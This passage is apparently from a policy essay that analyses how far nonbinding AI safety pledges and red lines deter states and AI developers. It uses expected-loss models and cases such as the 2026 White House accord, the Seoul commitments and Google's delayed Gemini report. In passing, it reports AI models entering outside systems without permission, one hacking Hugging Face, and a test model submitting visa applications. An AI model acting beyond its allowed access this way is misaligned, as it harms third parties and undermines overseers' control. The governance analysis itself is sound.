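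The two governments whose conduct matters most are not among the Paris signatories, so they lose no reputation for compliance by doing what the signatories promised not to do. Guterres said at Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. If he meant the United States and China, both have made a promise in only one of these four texts, the Biden–Xi statement, and a breach of that promise would be the hardest to detect.

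A state that refuses to join an agreement may also look uncooperative, as Guzman conceded in his exchange with Alford. Staying out of an AI red line probably does little harm to the reputations of the United States and China. Each can point to the other's absence, and governments that depend on American or Chinese AI have little wish to criticize them for it.

### A state-run model without an off switch

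Suppose the defence ministry of a Paris Call signatory trains a frontier model and starts using it to run military supply networks. The country's AI authority has adopted a safety standard that requires anyone operating such a model to be able to shut it down within minutes. Building a shutdown mechanism would delay the project by six months, so the ministry goes ahead without one.

Other governments would probably not find out about a breach for some time. The Paris Call created no inspectorate, and the signatories promised to publish only the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations, which a defence ministry would say excludes its own. An employee might use the whistleblower channel, but it reports to the same government. The secret would most likely get out through an accident, such as the model disrupting foreign ports for a day while its operators try to stop it. Tracing the model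 to the state would then be easier than tracing a hacking campaign, because the ministry's own contractors and suppliers would know whose system it was. The chance of detection is perhaps 30%.

The accused government could argue that the shutdown clause applies to "developers of frontier models", which are listed separately from "policy makers", and that it is only a policy maker. The word "developers" adequately covers a ministry that trains its own model, but such a ministry could also defend itself on other grounds. The clause gives "restrictions, pauses or shutdowns" as examples of what a fail-safe mechanism might do, so a ministry that could restrict its model but not turn it off might claim that this was enough.

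That would leave the promise to ensure strict compliance with national standards. The ministry has clearly violated the standard as written. But the government controls the authority that wrote it, and could produce an exemption for defence, perhaps one dated before the accident. It could then use the two-stage defence that Morse and Pratt describe, first denying a violation and later playing it down. Suppose there is a 40% chance that other governments, once they know the facts, conclude that the government broke its word.

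The other signatories are the most likely to think less of the government, especially those that rely on its evaluations and incident reports. If Downs and Jones are right that a state has separate reputations in different policy areas, its trade partners will care little. Countries whose ports were disrupted would be furious, but they would be nearly as angry with a state that had signed nothing, so only the extra distrust from the broken commitment counts towards the government's exposure. Companies that the government regulates would also notice, and would quickly ask why they must install a mechanism that the ministry did without.

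Excluding the state from the alert system would be a poor punishment, because the other signatories would not hear about its next accident. They would more likely keep it in, trust its reports less and ask for outside checks before relying on its test results. Suppose the state's future AI cooperation with them is worth 100, and an acknowledged breach lowers that by 5%. Its other international deals are worth 1,000 and fall by 0.2%. The state's total loss is then 5 + 2 = 7.

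Once the government has decided to break the promise, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 × 7 = 0.84. If it saw a 10% chance of ever doing this when it signed, its exposure then was only 0.084. If a six-month head start is worth 3 to the ministry, the promise won't stop it, because the gain exceeds the expected loss of 0.84.

| | Chance of detection | Chance that others call it a breach | Loss if they do | Expected loss |
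|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The Paris Call as it stands** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 7 | 0.84 |
| **A clause that plainly covers state-run models** | 0.3 | 0.9 | 7 | 1.89 |
| **Outside inspections** | 0.9 | 0.4 | 7 | 2.52 |
| **Clear clause and inspections** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 7 | 5.67 |
| **The Call as it stands, with trade worth 20 also at risk** | 0.3 | 0.4 | 27 | 3.24 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a clearer text or better monitoring may achieve little alone. Without inspectors, the ministry can expect to keep its secret even if the clause is clear, and if the clause is vague, it can dispute what inspectors report. A clear clause and inspectors together raise the expected loss nearly sevenfold, to well above the 3 the ministry would gain. But a government would be less willing to sign a promise that is both clear and inspected, particularly for its armed forces.

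The last row reflects a proposal by Macron. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the Paris Call's principles, allAfrica reports. Losing trade as well as trust could be enough to change the ministry's decision. But Macron's condition was agreeing to the principles, which the ministry's government has already done. It could break its promise and keep selling unless other countries also made access depend on keeping the promise. If they did, they would have to settle the same argument about whether the ministry had really broken it, with money at stake.

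Mottley suggested a condition that would avoid that argument. She said a country that buys access to an AI model should be able to cut it off in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". The buyer could then act without first proving that anyone had broken an international promise. The condition would help only with models that a country buys, though, and the defence ministry's model isn't for sale.

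## How much does a nonbinding AI red line expose a developer?

A company that sells AI models has more to lose from breaking a promise than the defence ministry in that example, because each customer can leave independently. A bank that no longer trusts the company can switch to a competitor when its contract ends, whatever other banks do, while a government still has to deal with a neighbour it no longer trusts. Free-riding, which makes states slow to punish each other, is much less of a problem here.

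Companies also need investors, insurers and staff. Investors can sell their shares, and insurers can raise premiums or refuse cover, much as lenders charge more after a default. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI claims from business policies. Staff can quit, as Jan Leike did in May 2024. He had co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control very capable AI. He said publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products, and joined Anthropic the same month.

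Anthropic gained from OpenAI's loss in that case. Guzman thinks penalties between states mostly destroy value, but when customers and researchers move from one developer to another, rivals collect much of what the violator loses. If those rivals signed the same promise, the signatories' combined loss is small even when the violator is badly hurt. Loss avoidance is therefore a weaker reason for companies than for states to keep their promises soft. A company may still want a soft promise to limit its own losses if it breaks it.

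Brewster's point about short horizons applies only partly to AI developers. Mark Zuckerberg has run Meta since 2004, longer than any elected leader can expect to stay in office. But a company that thinks the next year or two will decide who leads the industry may care as little about later losses as a government facing an election.

### When a voluntary promise becomes a legal claim

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may end up in court, because domestic law punishes false statements to customers, investors and public buyers, even if the company was not required to make them.

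In the United States the main route is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection agency, set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. It has to show that:

1. a company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers;
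2. consumers who were misled would have been acting reasonably in the circumstances;
3. the point was material, meaning likely to affect what they bought or did.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone lost money.

The FTC used this test against Facebook in November 2011. Facebook had given some outside apps a "Verified" badge and said it had checked their security, which the FTC alleged it had not done. Facebook had also said it followed the Safe Harbor principles, a scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. Joining Safe Harbor was voluntary, but once Facebook told users that it complied, the FTC could treat a failure to comply as deception.

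Facebook settled without paying a fine or admitting the charges. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required an outside audit every two years for 20 years. Breaking an order carries penalties that the first offence does not. In July 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of breaking this one. Its share price rose on the day newspapers reported the figure, presumably because investors had feared worse.

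An AI company would run the same risk if it told business customers that an independent auditor had approved its safety controls when none had. That claim is specific, a reasonable buyer would believe it, and it could easily decide a sale. Saying "We take safety seriously" probably wouldn't create that risk, because it's too vague to mislead anyone about a fact.

This part of the law deters hidden breaches far better than open ones. A promise about the future is misleading if the company never meant to keep it, or if the company drops it but lets people go on relying on it. A company that announces a new policy before changing its conduct usually hasn't deceived anyone, so it is much harder to hold liable.

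Private citizens can't sue under Section 5, but states have similar laws. In 1998 Marc Kasky, a Californian activist, sued Nike over its public statements about working conditions at its Asian suppliers. Nike argued that free speech protected them. In 2002 California's Supreme Court ruled by four to three that such statements could count as commercial speech, which false-advertising law covers, and Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. (Californian voters have since limited such suits to people who lost money or property.)

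Investors can recover more, but they also have to prove more, including that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the falsehood caused their loss. Massey Energy's shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record after an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 miners in 2010, and the case settled for $265 million. A government customer can also write a promise into a contract. If the company then knowingly bills for the work while hiding a breach that would have mattered to the buyer, the federal False Claims Act allows triple damages.

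California has turned AI companies' own safety promises into legal duties. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The companies still write the frameworks and may change them if they publish the new version and their reasons. The penalty is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the disclosure requirement probably matters more.

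Some of the worst conduct is illegal whether or not anyone promised to avoid it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI after one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The main claim rests on California's computer-access law, not on any pledge, and the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the model acted autonomously. A developer's exposure from a red line therefore includes only the extra loss caused by the promise.

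### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Google and Meta stayed out of the Paris Call six weeks later.

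Each company promised four "layers of controls and audits", which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways".
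2. An internal team with the power to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

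Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The text leaves room for such requirements later ("it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations"), but the companies committed themselves whether or not that happens.

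Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, treated it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had already promised to (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Compliance with those steps will therefore not show whether the accord changed anything.

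The clause on hacking comes closest to an AI red line of anything in the text, and it covers a failure that had already occurred at three of the six companies. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The clause could mean that a company breaks its promise whenever a model does this again, even by accident, or only that the company must have controls meant to prevent it. A company accused of a breach would choose the second, looser reading, and the rest of the text supports that reading because it is all about controls.

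On 4 October, Trump named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). One of them is the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). A few days earlier, Trump had left the FTC off his list of agencies that would go after misuse of AI. The chairman now helps to run a voluntary scheme whose members his own agency could prosecute for lying about it. That could make the threat of prosecution more credible, or make the agency reluctant to embarrass its partners.

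The task force first acted after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). In mid-October, the task force told the labs to report incidents and warned, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The warning has no legal power behind it, so its force depends on what else the administration can do to a company, such as buying less from it.

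On 3 December the companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists.

| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| **31 December 2026** | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| **31 December 2026** | Hired an external auditor |
| **31 December 2026** | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
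| **31 January 2027** | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| **31 January 2027** | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance (an aim only) |

The deadlines make some breaches much easier to spot. Anyone can check on New Year's Day whether Nvidia has announced a roadmap. But the deadlines are as voluntary as the accord, the auditors have no date by which they must finish, and none of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditors' findings.

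Facebook's experience suggests that a private audit may achieve little. PwC, the accounting firm that audited Facebook under the FTC order, reported that the company's privacy controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of its users. An auditor that an AI developer chooses and pays, and that reports to the developer's board, could miss just as much.

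### What happened to the earlier pledges

The accord is at least the third collective promise of its kind. In July 2023 seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They promised, among other things, to have internal and outside testers attack their models before release to find weaknesses, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to publish reports on what significant new models could do.

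The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first and four more signed later. The twenty include all six companies that signed the 2026 accord. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

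That is a real red line, and a much stricter one than anything in the 2026 accord, but each company draws its own. A company can keep the promise by setting thresholds it never expects to reach. Even so, only 12 of the 20 had published a framework by the end of 2025, according to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and tracks these policies. Outsiders could see without inspectors that the other eight had missed the deadline.

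*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments. The study broke the eight commitments into detailed criteria and gave each company credit for every criterion it had publicly shown it met. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

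A zero for weight security means that a company had published no evidence of protecting its model weights. It may still have protected them, since good security teams don't publish much. The study also covers companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, for which some of the promises made little sense. Its scores are best read as a measure of q, the chance that an outsider can detect a broken promise. For the promise about weights, that chance was close to zero at most of the companies.

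Other groups have scored the safety practices themselves. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade companies in six areas, and it published a new set of grades in December 2025.

| | SaferAI's score, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute's grade, December 2025 | Signed at Seoul? |
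|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | 35% | C+ | Yes |
| **OpenAI** | 33% | C+ | Yes |
| **Google DeepMind** | 20% | C | Yes |
| **Meta** | 22% | D | Yes |
| **xAI** | 18% | D | Yes |
| **DeepSeek** | Not rated | D | No |
| **Alibaba** | Not rated | D− | No |

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) applied 65 criteria, taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to the twelve frameworks published after the Seoul summit. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so the low scores can't be entirely due to criteria that nobody knows how to meet.

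These scores reflect the graders' views of good risk management, and companies that answer questionnaires tend to do better than those that ignore them. The scores also can't separate the effect of making a promise from existing differences between companies that make one and those that don't. The comparison with developers that never signed isn't encouraging. Meta and xAI signed at Seoul but got the same grade as DeepSeek, which didn't. Anthropic and OpenAI did better, but both had published safety frameworks before the summit. This looks more like von Stein's screening than a promise changing companies' behavior, though a comparison of seven companies can't settle it.

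### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model, on 25 March 2025 and opened it to all users of its chatbot within days, without publishing a safety report. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports for significant new models, and promised at Seoul to be open about how it carried out its safety commitments.

In early April, TechCrunch and Fortune pointed out the missing report. Google replied that the release was experimental and that documentation would follow. It published a short model card in mid-April, about three weeks after the release, and outside experts complained that the card left out most of what they needed to judge the risks. Google published more detail later. In late August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google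 said it was honouring them.

It's hard to find anything Google lost. No regulator acted, and in July the US Defense Department gave Google a contract worth up to $200 million. The Gemini app grew from about 400 million monthly users in May to 650 million in October. By the day of the letter, Alphabet, Google's parent company, was worth about a quarter more than on the day of the release. Google might have grown faster with a clean record, and nobody can observe whether it would have, but a loss too small to notice among ordinary market movements is too small to deter much.

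The promise was partly to blame, because the Seoul text set no deadline for reporting on a new model. Google could say that a late report still kept the promise, and the label "experimental" gave it a second excuse. In the earlier formula, detection was certain and c was low. The breach was also mild. Nobody was hurt, and the missing document turned out to contain nothing alarming, so customers learned only that Google was late in publishing a report. They might react differently to a company that hid a dangerous result.

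Criticism may still have changed Google's habits. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and published a model card and a separate report under its own safety framework the same month. It might have done so even without the criticism, because the California law was about to take effect.

### Moving the line

Developers have another option that costs them even less than a quiet breach. They can rewrite the promise.

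In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It had made the pledge in 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some employees and human rights groups objected to the removal, but there was no protest on the scale of 2018. Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the next day, but analysts blamed the disappointing results and much higher spending plans it had reported on the same evening as the removal.

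In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous capabilities, so that it could adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. It said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would announce the adjustment publicly. A promise with this clause gives much weaker protection when companies are racing, because once one company releases a system without adequate safeguards, the others can weaken theirs too.

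Anthropic kept its commitment longer. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that pausing alone would leave the field to less careful companies, and promised regular public risk reports instead. Critics called this a broken promise, but investors seem not to have minded. Seven months later, Basu reports, the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion in a leaked share prospectus that also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

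The same month, Anthropic faced much harsher consequences for keeping a promise than it had for changing one. The Pentagon wanted to use its models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours, and Anthropic later went to court.

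Some customers did take Anthropic's side. Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps, estimated that Americans removed the ChatGPT app nearly four times as often the next day as the day before, and Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. This is about the best evidence available that ordinary users will punish an AI company over a red line. But they noticed only after a public fight with a president, and people who delete a free app account for a small part of either company's revenue.

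These cases suggest that L, the loss once everyone agrees a promise is broken, is often smaller for a developer than one would expect from the number of audiences it has. Customers mostly buy on quality and price. Investors seem to forgive nearly anything that doesn't threaten growth. Even after the NYT reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, the company was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. It had also just delayed its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is a kind of loss, though a voluntary one.

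### A reputation that companies share

Customers and voters may also blame the wrong developer, or all developers. Few people could say which developer's model hacked which target in the summer of 2026. When outsiders can't tell firms apart, a breach by one lowers their opinion of the whole industry, and the violator bears only part of the loss. Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett, who study business and the environment, call this a reputation commons, comparing it to a shared pasture that anyone can overgraze.

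Suppose six equal companies have all promised a safety check that costs 15. If one of them skips it, there is a 40% chance that the public finds out, which costs the industry 60 in lost business and new regulation.

| Whom do outsiders blame? | Violator's loss if the breach comes out | Violator's expected loss | Loss to each of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The whole industry** | 10 | 4 | 10 |
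| **Half the blame on the violator, half on the industry** | 35 | 14 | 5 |
| **Only the violator** | 60 | 24 | 0 |

A company saves 15 by skipping the check, so it will do so in the first two cases. If all six skip it because outsiders blame the whole industry, each saves 15 and can expect to lose 24. They would all have been better off keeping their word. (A company with half the market would bear half of a shared loss, so the biggest firms have the most reason to behave.)

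The American chemical industry faced this problem after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. The public didn't distinguish much between chemical companies, and in 1989 the industry's trade association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members promised to follow detailed codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. For the first decade the association did not require outside audits, and it was not known for expelling members who broke the codes.

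King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's emissions by toxicity and compared them with those of other plants of the same size and industry. Firms that polluted heavily for their industry were more likely to join the programme, and after it began, members improved more slowly than nonmembers. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, compared members' plants with closely similar ones and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%.

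Responsible Care gave every member the same badge without checking any of them, so the firms with the most to hide benefited most from joining. This is the reverse of the screening that von Stein found with Article VIII.

Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, does seem to have reassured investors. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that an accident at one chemical company also lowered the share prices of others, and that this spillover shrank after the programme began. But there was little sign that the programme had reduced members' emissions.

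The program did better on accidents. In a companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident at a plant by about 69%. People quickly learn whose plant exploded, but emissions drift and only specialists read the statistics. The two results fit the table above quite well, although firms also had more of their own money at stake in an explosion.

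Sanctions and outside checks seem to help with less visible breaches too. Lenox and Nash (2003), in *Industry self-regulation and adverse selection*, compared four trade associations' programmes and found that a credible threat of expulsion kept a programme from filling up with heavy polluters. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires firms to pass an outside audit but has no serious punishment beyond loss of the certificate. Across about 3,000 American plants, certified plants cut their emissions more than they otherwise would have. Responsible Care also began to require outside certification in the 2000s.

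The 2026 accord includes an outside audit but no way to expel a member. Trump's answer was that the companies are "going to be policing each other," according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. There is some evidence for this. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised it by name, and xAI published a model card the following month. Rivals understand the technology, and they gain customers if a competitor is blamed.

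Other companies have less reason to expose a breach when they have committed the same one, or when a scandal would lead to regulation of them all. In the first row of the table, each of the other five companies loses 10 if the breach comes out, so all of them would rather it stayed secret. An auditor could change that by helping outsiders tell a careful company from a careless one, but only if the companies let outsiders read the auditor's report.

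## Would a treaty hold an AI red line better than a nonbinding promise?

Guzman doubts that reputation restrains states much when the stakes are very high. His 2002 article on compliance concluded that the laws of war, territorial limits and arms agreements "are unlikely to be affected by international law". *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* quotes and disputes this conclusion. A state that breaks its word can lose only so much trust, while there is no fixed limit to what it might gain. This problem affects treaties as well as soft law, and it is probably worst for promises about the most powerful AI systems, because a government may think that whoever builds one first will have a lasting lead.

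### A bigger prize for cheating

Suppose that in the repeated game, where keeping the agreement brings 3 a year, cheating brings 20 at first instead of 5. The immediate gain rises from 2 to 17, but the later loss is still 2 a year. If detection is certain, cooperation holds when

20 − 3 ≤ 2d/(1 − d),

so the discount factor, d, has to be at least 17/19, or about 0.89. With the original payoffs it had to be only 0.5.

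Few politicians are that patient. If a leader cares only about her years in office and has the same chance of losing office every year, her discount factor is her chance of staying in office another year. At 0.5 she can expect to last about two years, and at 0.89 more than nine.

When the gain from cheating is large, the other side also has to be almost sure of catching the violator. At a discount factor of 0.9, a violator who is caught loses 18. An 11% chance of detection is therefore enough to deter cheating that gains 2, but deterring a gain of 17 takes a 94% chance.

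Now suppose that cheating may give the violator a lead so large that nobody can punish it afterwards. If e is the chance of that and q is the chance of detection, the condition becomes

20 − 3 ≤ (1 − e)·q·2d/(1 − d).

| Chance that the violator gets beyond punishment (e) | Lowest d that deters if detection is certain | Lowest d that deters if detection is a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.895 | 0.944 |
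| 0.25 | 0.919 | 0.958 |
| 0.5 | 0.944 | 0.971 |
| 0.9 | 0.988 | 0.994 |

These figures are probably too low. The formula still assigns 3 a year to a state that the others can no longer punish, but a state that dominated all the others would presumably receive more.

A treaty doesn't solve this problem. Its heavier penalties also come after the breach, so the factor 1 − e shrinks them by the same proportion as the penalties for breaking soft law. A government that wrongly believes e is 0.9 will act as though it were, so it hardly matters whether a decisive lead is really possible. If governments believe the race will be over by a certain year, the game has a known last round, and cooperation can unravel backwards from there.

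### Secrecy and permanent harm

A treaty makes violations of an AI red line no easier to detect than a nonbinding promise does, unless it also brings inspectors. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they can't show what a data centre is computing, and a forbidden training run may look much like a permitted one from outside. By watching chip purchases and electricity use, other governments can learn that somebody is training a large model, but not what it will be able to do.

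Some breaches would also do irreversible harm. In the repeated game, two states can suspend cooperation for two years and then resume it. They may not be able to resume it after someone releases a model that copies itself faster than people can delete it, or uses a model to design a pathogen. For such breaches, even a promise that states nearly always keep is not good enough, because if the chance of a breach is 1% each year, the chance of at least one within 20 years is 18%.

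Threats also do little to prevent accidents, except by making people more careful. So where the harm would be permanent, an agreement has to catch preparations for a breach rather than rely on penalties afterwards, for instance by requiring developers to register large training runs and test models before using them.

### Why reputation may have less work to do

Crossing some red lines would be dangerous for the violator itself, because a model that escapes its developers' control could damage their own country's computers, banks and hospitals. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that a forbidden model will escape and cause it damage worth 100. Its expected gain from cheating falls from 17 to 7, and the discount factor needed to deter it drops from 0.89 to 0.78, assuming certain detection and no chance that cheating puts it beyond punishment. If it saw a 20% chance, it would have nothing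 to gain from cheating, even without the threat of punishment.

But a government that puts the chance at 1% still expects to gain 16. When several governments could cross the line, the one that worries least is the most likely to do so, and its estimate may well be wrong. Shared research on how likely models are to escape could therefore strengthen this kind of red line as much as a larger penalty would. It would help much less with a ban on using AI for mass surveillance, for example, because a government that breaks that rule doesn't expect to be among the victims.

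A written line may also help other states act together. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that breaching a security promise draws attention to a threat and makes it easier for others to agree on a response. In one of its examples, Soviet violations of wartime agreements helped bring a new Western alliance together in the late 1940s. On this view, a state that arms itself within agreed limits looks less threatening than one that exceeds them. The article is about international law, but its argument seems to depend more on the line being clear and public than on it being legally binding. One weakness that matters for AI is that a breach no longer brings states together if they have stopped seeing it as a sign of danger because the rule is obsolete.

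Retaliation could make up some of the shortfall. At a discount factor of 0.8, the violator loses 8 when the other side stops cooperating, so other penalties would have to take away at least 9 more to outweigh a gain of 17. Advanced chips are an obvious thing to withhold because so few companies can make them, and cloud computing is another. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which came from meetings between leading scientists from China, Western countries and elsewhere, proposed giving a country access to global markets only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met a common standard. That condition would catch a government that signed a red line and then did nothing about it, which Macron's market condition for the Paris Call would not.

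These sanctions have to hurt before the violator's lead makes it independent of its suppliers. They also work less well if they are already in use. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, whether or not China keeps any promise about AI, so the United States has less left to threaten. It could offer to relax the restrictions in return for compliance, which might work better. Punishing the United States would be harder still. American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, but neither Taiwan nor the Netherlands would lightly cut off the country it relies on for defence.

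### When a breach would be a disaster

Under loss avoidance, a treaty is the better choice once a breach does enough harm. In the earlier example, where a breach did joint harm of 40, a treaty saved 4.5 by preventing some breaches but added penalties of 5 for the rest, so soft law was slightly better.

If the harm is 400 instead, a treaty that lowers the chance of a breach from 30% to 20% saves 0.10 × (400 + 5) = 40.5. The extra penalties still come to 5, so the treaty is now much better than the nonbinding promise.

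| Joint harm from a breach | What the treaty saves | Extra penalties under the treaty | Reduction in breaches at which the treaty breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4.5 | 5 | 11.1 percentage points |
| 400 | 40.5 | 5 | 1.2 percentage points |
| 4,000 | 400.5 | 5 | 0.1 percentage points |

If the chance of a breach under the treaty is 20% and the harm is 400, soft law is better only if the treaty has lowered that chance by less than about 1.2 percentage points. A treaty might fail to achieve even that small a reduction. If every tempted government stood to gain far more than 30, neither form would stop any of them, and the treaty would only add to the losses. More likely, governments will face temptations of many sizes. A treaty might then stop a ministry from skipping a safety test to save three months, even if it couldn't stop a race for world dominance.

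The calculation also leaves out everyone who hasn't signed. Guzman uses acid rain to illustrate the general problem. If 30% of the harm from Canadian pollution falls on the United States, Canada will count only the other 70% when it sets its own rules. An agreement between the two countries can correct this, but only for the harm they do to each other.

Suppose a breach of an AI red line would do 400 units of harm, 40 to the countries that signed and 360 to the rest of the world. The signatories will count only the 40 and choose soft law, although the world as a whole would be much better off with a treaty. Each country that joins adds its own share of the harm to the calculation, which is a reason to want many members even if most of them will never train a frontier model.

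### The case for starting with soft law

A better treaty is no use if the countries that matter won't sign it. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) think that neither the United States nor China would accept an enforceable agreement on frontier AI at present. The United States can regulate its own companies, so it sees no reason to let an international agreement constrain them. China won't let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training processes, which Wilkinson and colleagues say verification would require.

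The two governments have still made promises that need neither legislative approval nor inspections. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for discussing AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). In November, they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI, although neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The Shenzhen agreement at least renews, under the current American president, something like the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima, but it is no clearer than the original.

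Soft law is also said to suit a fast-changing technology. Even Fauchet (2026), who argues for stronger rules in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, expects any AI standard to need revisiting within a year or two. But Guzman points out that states can write any amendment procedure they like into a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals already covered, even for countries that voted against. So fast change is an argument only against treaties that are hard to amend, though many are.

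### The case for starting with binding law

Fauchet's main complaint is that voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". A company that adopts stricter standards than its rivals falls behind, and so does a country. Each will hold back only if it expects the others to, which is why credibility matters so much here. (His evidence that global agreements can work is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Fear of retaliation surely explains a good part of that.)

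Guzman notes that a government may also choose a treaty to bind its own legislature and agencies more firmly. This is especially useful for AI, because states make the international promises while companies build most of the models. A minister can't send inspectors into a private data centre based on a joint statement alone, and needs either the company's consent or a law.

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on how companies develop and release frontier models can be verified, reported and independently audited. If they are right, the obstacle to verification is more political than technical. On 12 November 2026, the European Parliament called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation as part of a broader resolution, which passed by 405 votes to 133, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter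 AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026).

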